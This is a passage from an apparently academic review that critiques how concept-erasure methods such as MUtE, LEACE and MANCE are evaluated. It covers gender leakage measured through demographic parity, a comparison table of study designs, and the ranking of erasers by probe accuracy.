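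The same paper also trained classifiers to predict profession from the erased vectors, and measured how much their predictions differed between men and women. Its measure, called demographic parity, adds up the differences in how often each of the 28 professions is predicted:

$$DP = \sum_{y} \big|\,P(\hat Y = y \mid Z=0) - P(\hat Y = y \mid Z=1)\,\big|$$

For MUtE, this sum was 0.391, compared with 0.572 for the original vectors. A predicted profession can serve as a guess at gender, by naming the gender for which that prediction is more common. By the formula for cells in the section on certificates, the guess has a balanced accuracy of

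$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac{DP}{4} = 0.5 + 0.098 = 59.8\%.$$

The prediction is computed from the erased vector alone, so the vector must contain at least this much information about gender. The best guess of gender from the predicted profession would be right at least 56% of the time, and sampling noise in 98,344 biographies accounts for well under one percentage point. The dedicated gender probe reached only 53.2%, so it missed gender information that the paper's fairness table shows. For the tweets, the same formula gives about 52% for guessing race from predicted sentiment, compared with the race probe's 50.2%.

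Two weaknesses described earlier could explain the miss. The gender probe trained for at most 20 passes through the data, and it trained on the same vectors used to fit the eraser. MUtE's own errors also give reason to expect some leakage, since it sometimes predicts the wrong concept value and applies the wrong transformation. Saillenfest acknowledges that these errors rule out a theoretical guarantee of perfect alignment.

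Information about gender is incompatible with a claim of independence even if it comes only through profession. Kumar and colleagues might reply that such information is not a failure, since the aim is to keep profession, and that is a reasonable position for a fair classifier. Part of the leak may also not come through profession. Among people who actually had a given profession, the classifier's success rate still differed between men and women by 9.1 points (a root mean square over professions), although some of that difference is noise from the rarest professions.

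### The evaluations side by side

The next table sets out the designs. Its margin row assumes two balanced classes, independent examples, a score of exactly 50% and no selection.

| | Elazar and Goldberg | Avitan and colleagues, text | Avitan and colleagues, images | Saillenfest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasers | Adversarial training | MANCE, LEACE, INLP, Obliviator and others | The same | MUtE and others |
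| Test examples | 10,000 | 2,400 | 300 | 6,599 to 98,344 |
| Probe | Network with one hidden layer | Network with 128 hidden units | The same | Small neural network |
| Baseline | 50% by design | Majority share | Majority share | Majority share |
| Runs behind each accuracy | One figure per setting | One figure per setting | One figure per setting | Average of five |
| Intervals or tests | None with the accuracies | None | None | Spread over runs, no test |
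| Choice of result | Attacker trained after the encoder is final | Step closest to chance on the test set | The same | Stops when a validation probe reaches the baseline |
| Tightest possible margin | 0.8 points | 1.7 points | 4.7 points | 0.3 (biographies), 0.9 (tweets) |
| Finding | Concept still present | Close to chance for the best method | Close to chance for the best method | At the majority baseline |

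None of these studies tests absence. Elazar and Goldberg show that a concept is present, which their design can support. Avitan and colleagues and Saillenfest report probe accuracy close to chance, but without an equivalence test or a planted signal. Simai and colleagues (whose encoder appeared in the section on direct tests) ran an independence test, but its null hypothesis was independence, so it could only find evidence of leakage. LEACE's proof is the only real argument for absence here, and it applies only to linear predictors.

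### Ranking methods

These experiments were probably meant to compare erasers, not certify them, and point estimates often suffice for comparison. In one text setting, LEACE and MANCE++ differ by more than 18 points, or about 18 standard errors, and the difference recurs across many models. No confidence interval is needed to see that MANCE++ hides more concept information from this probe.

Smaller differences need more careful interpretation. With a five-point budget, the average leakage on text was 0.7 points for MANCE+, which skips CovMatch, and 0.0 for MANCE++. These averages cover 39 settings, but the majority shares for gender and for safety are the same across all 13 models, which suggests that the models share test texts. If so, their errors would be related, and the averages would be less precise than averages from 39 independent experiments.

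Counts of settings "at chance" are worse for ranking methods than averages. An iterative method gets up to 60 attempts to come within half a point of chance and LEACE gets one, so the iterative method would rank higher on equally clean vectors. A method that makes the probe always give the same answer would also rank above one that leaves it guessing at random, even if both had removed the concept equally well.

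Much of this would be easy to fix. Avitan and colleagues already had 2,400 validation examples per text setting and could have used them to choose the step, then scored it once on the test set. They could also have used larger test sets. Their 300 test images came from a much larger official split, and the version of the biographies that Saillenfest used has 98,344 test examples, about 40 times as many as theirs. A stronger probe, trained on examples the eraser had not seen, would take more computing time but would probably change the results most.
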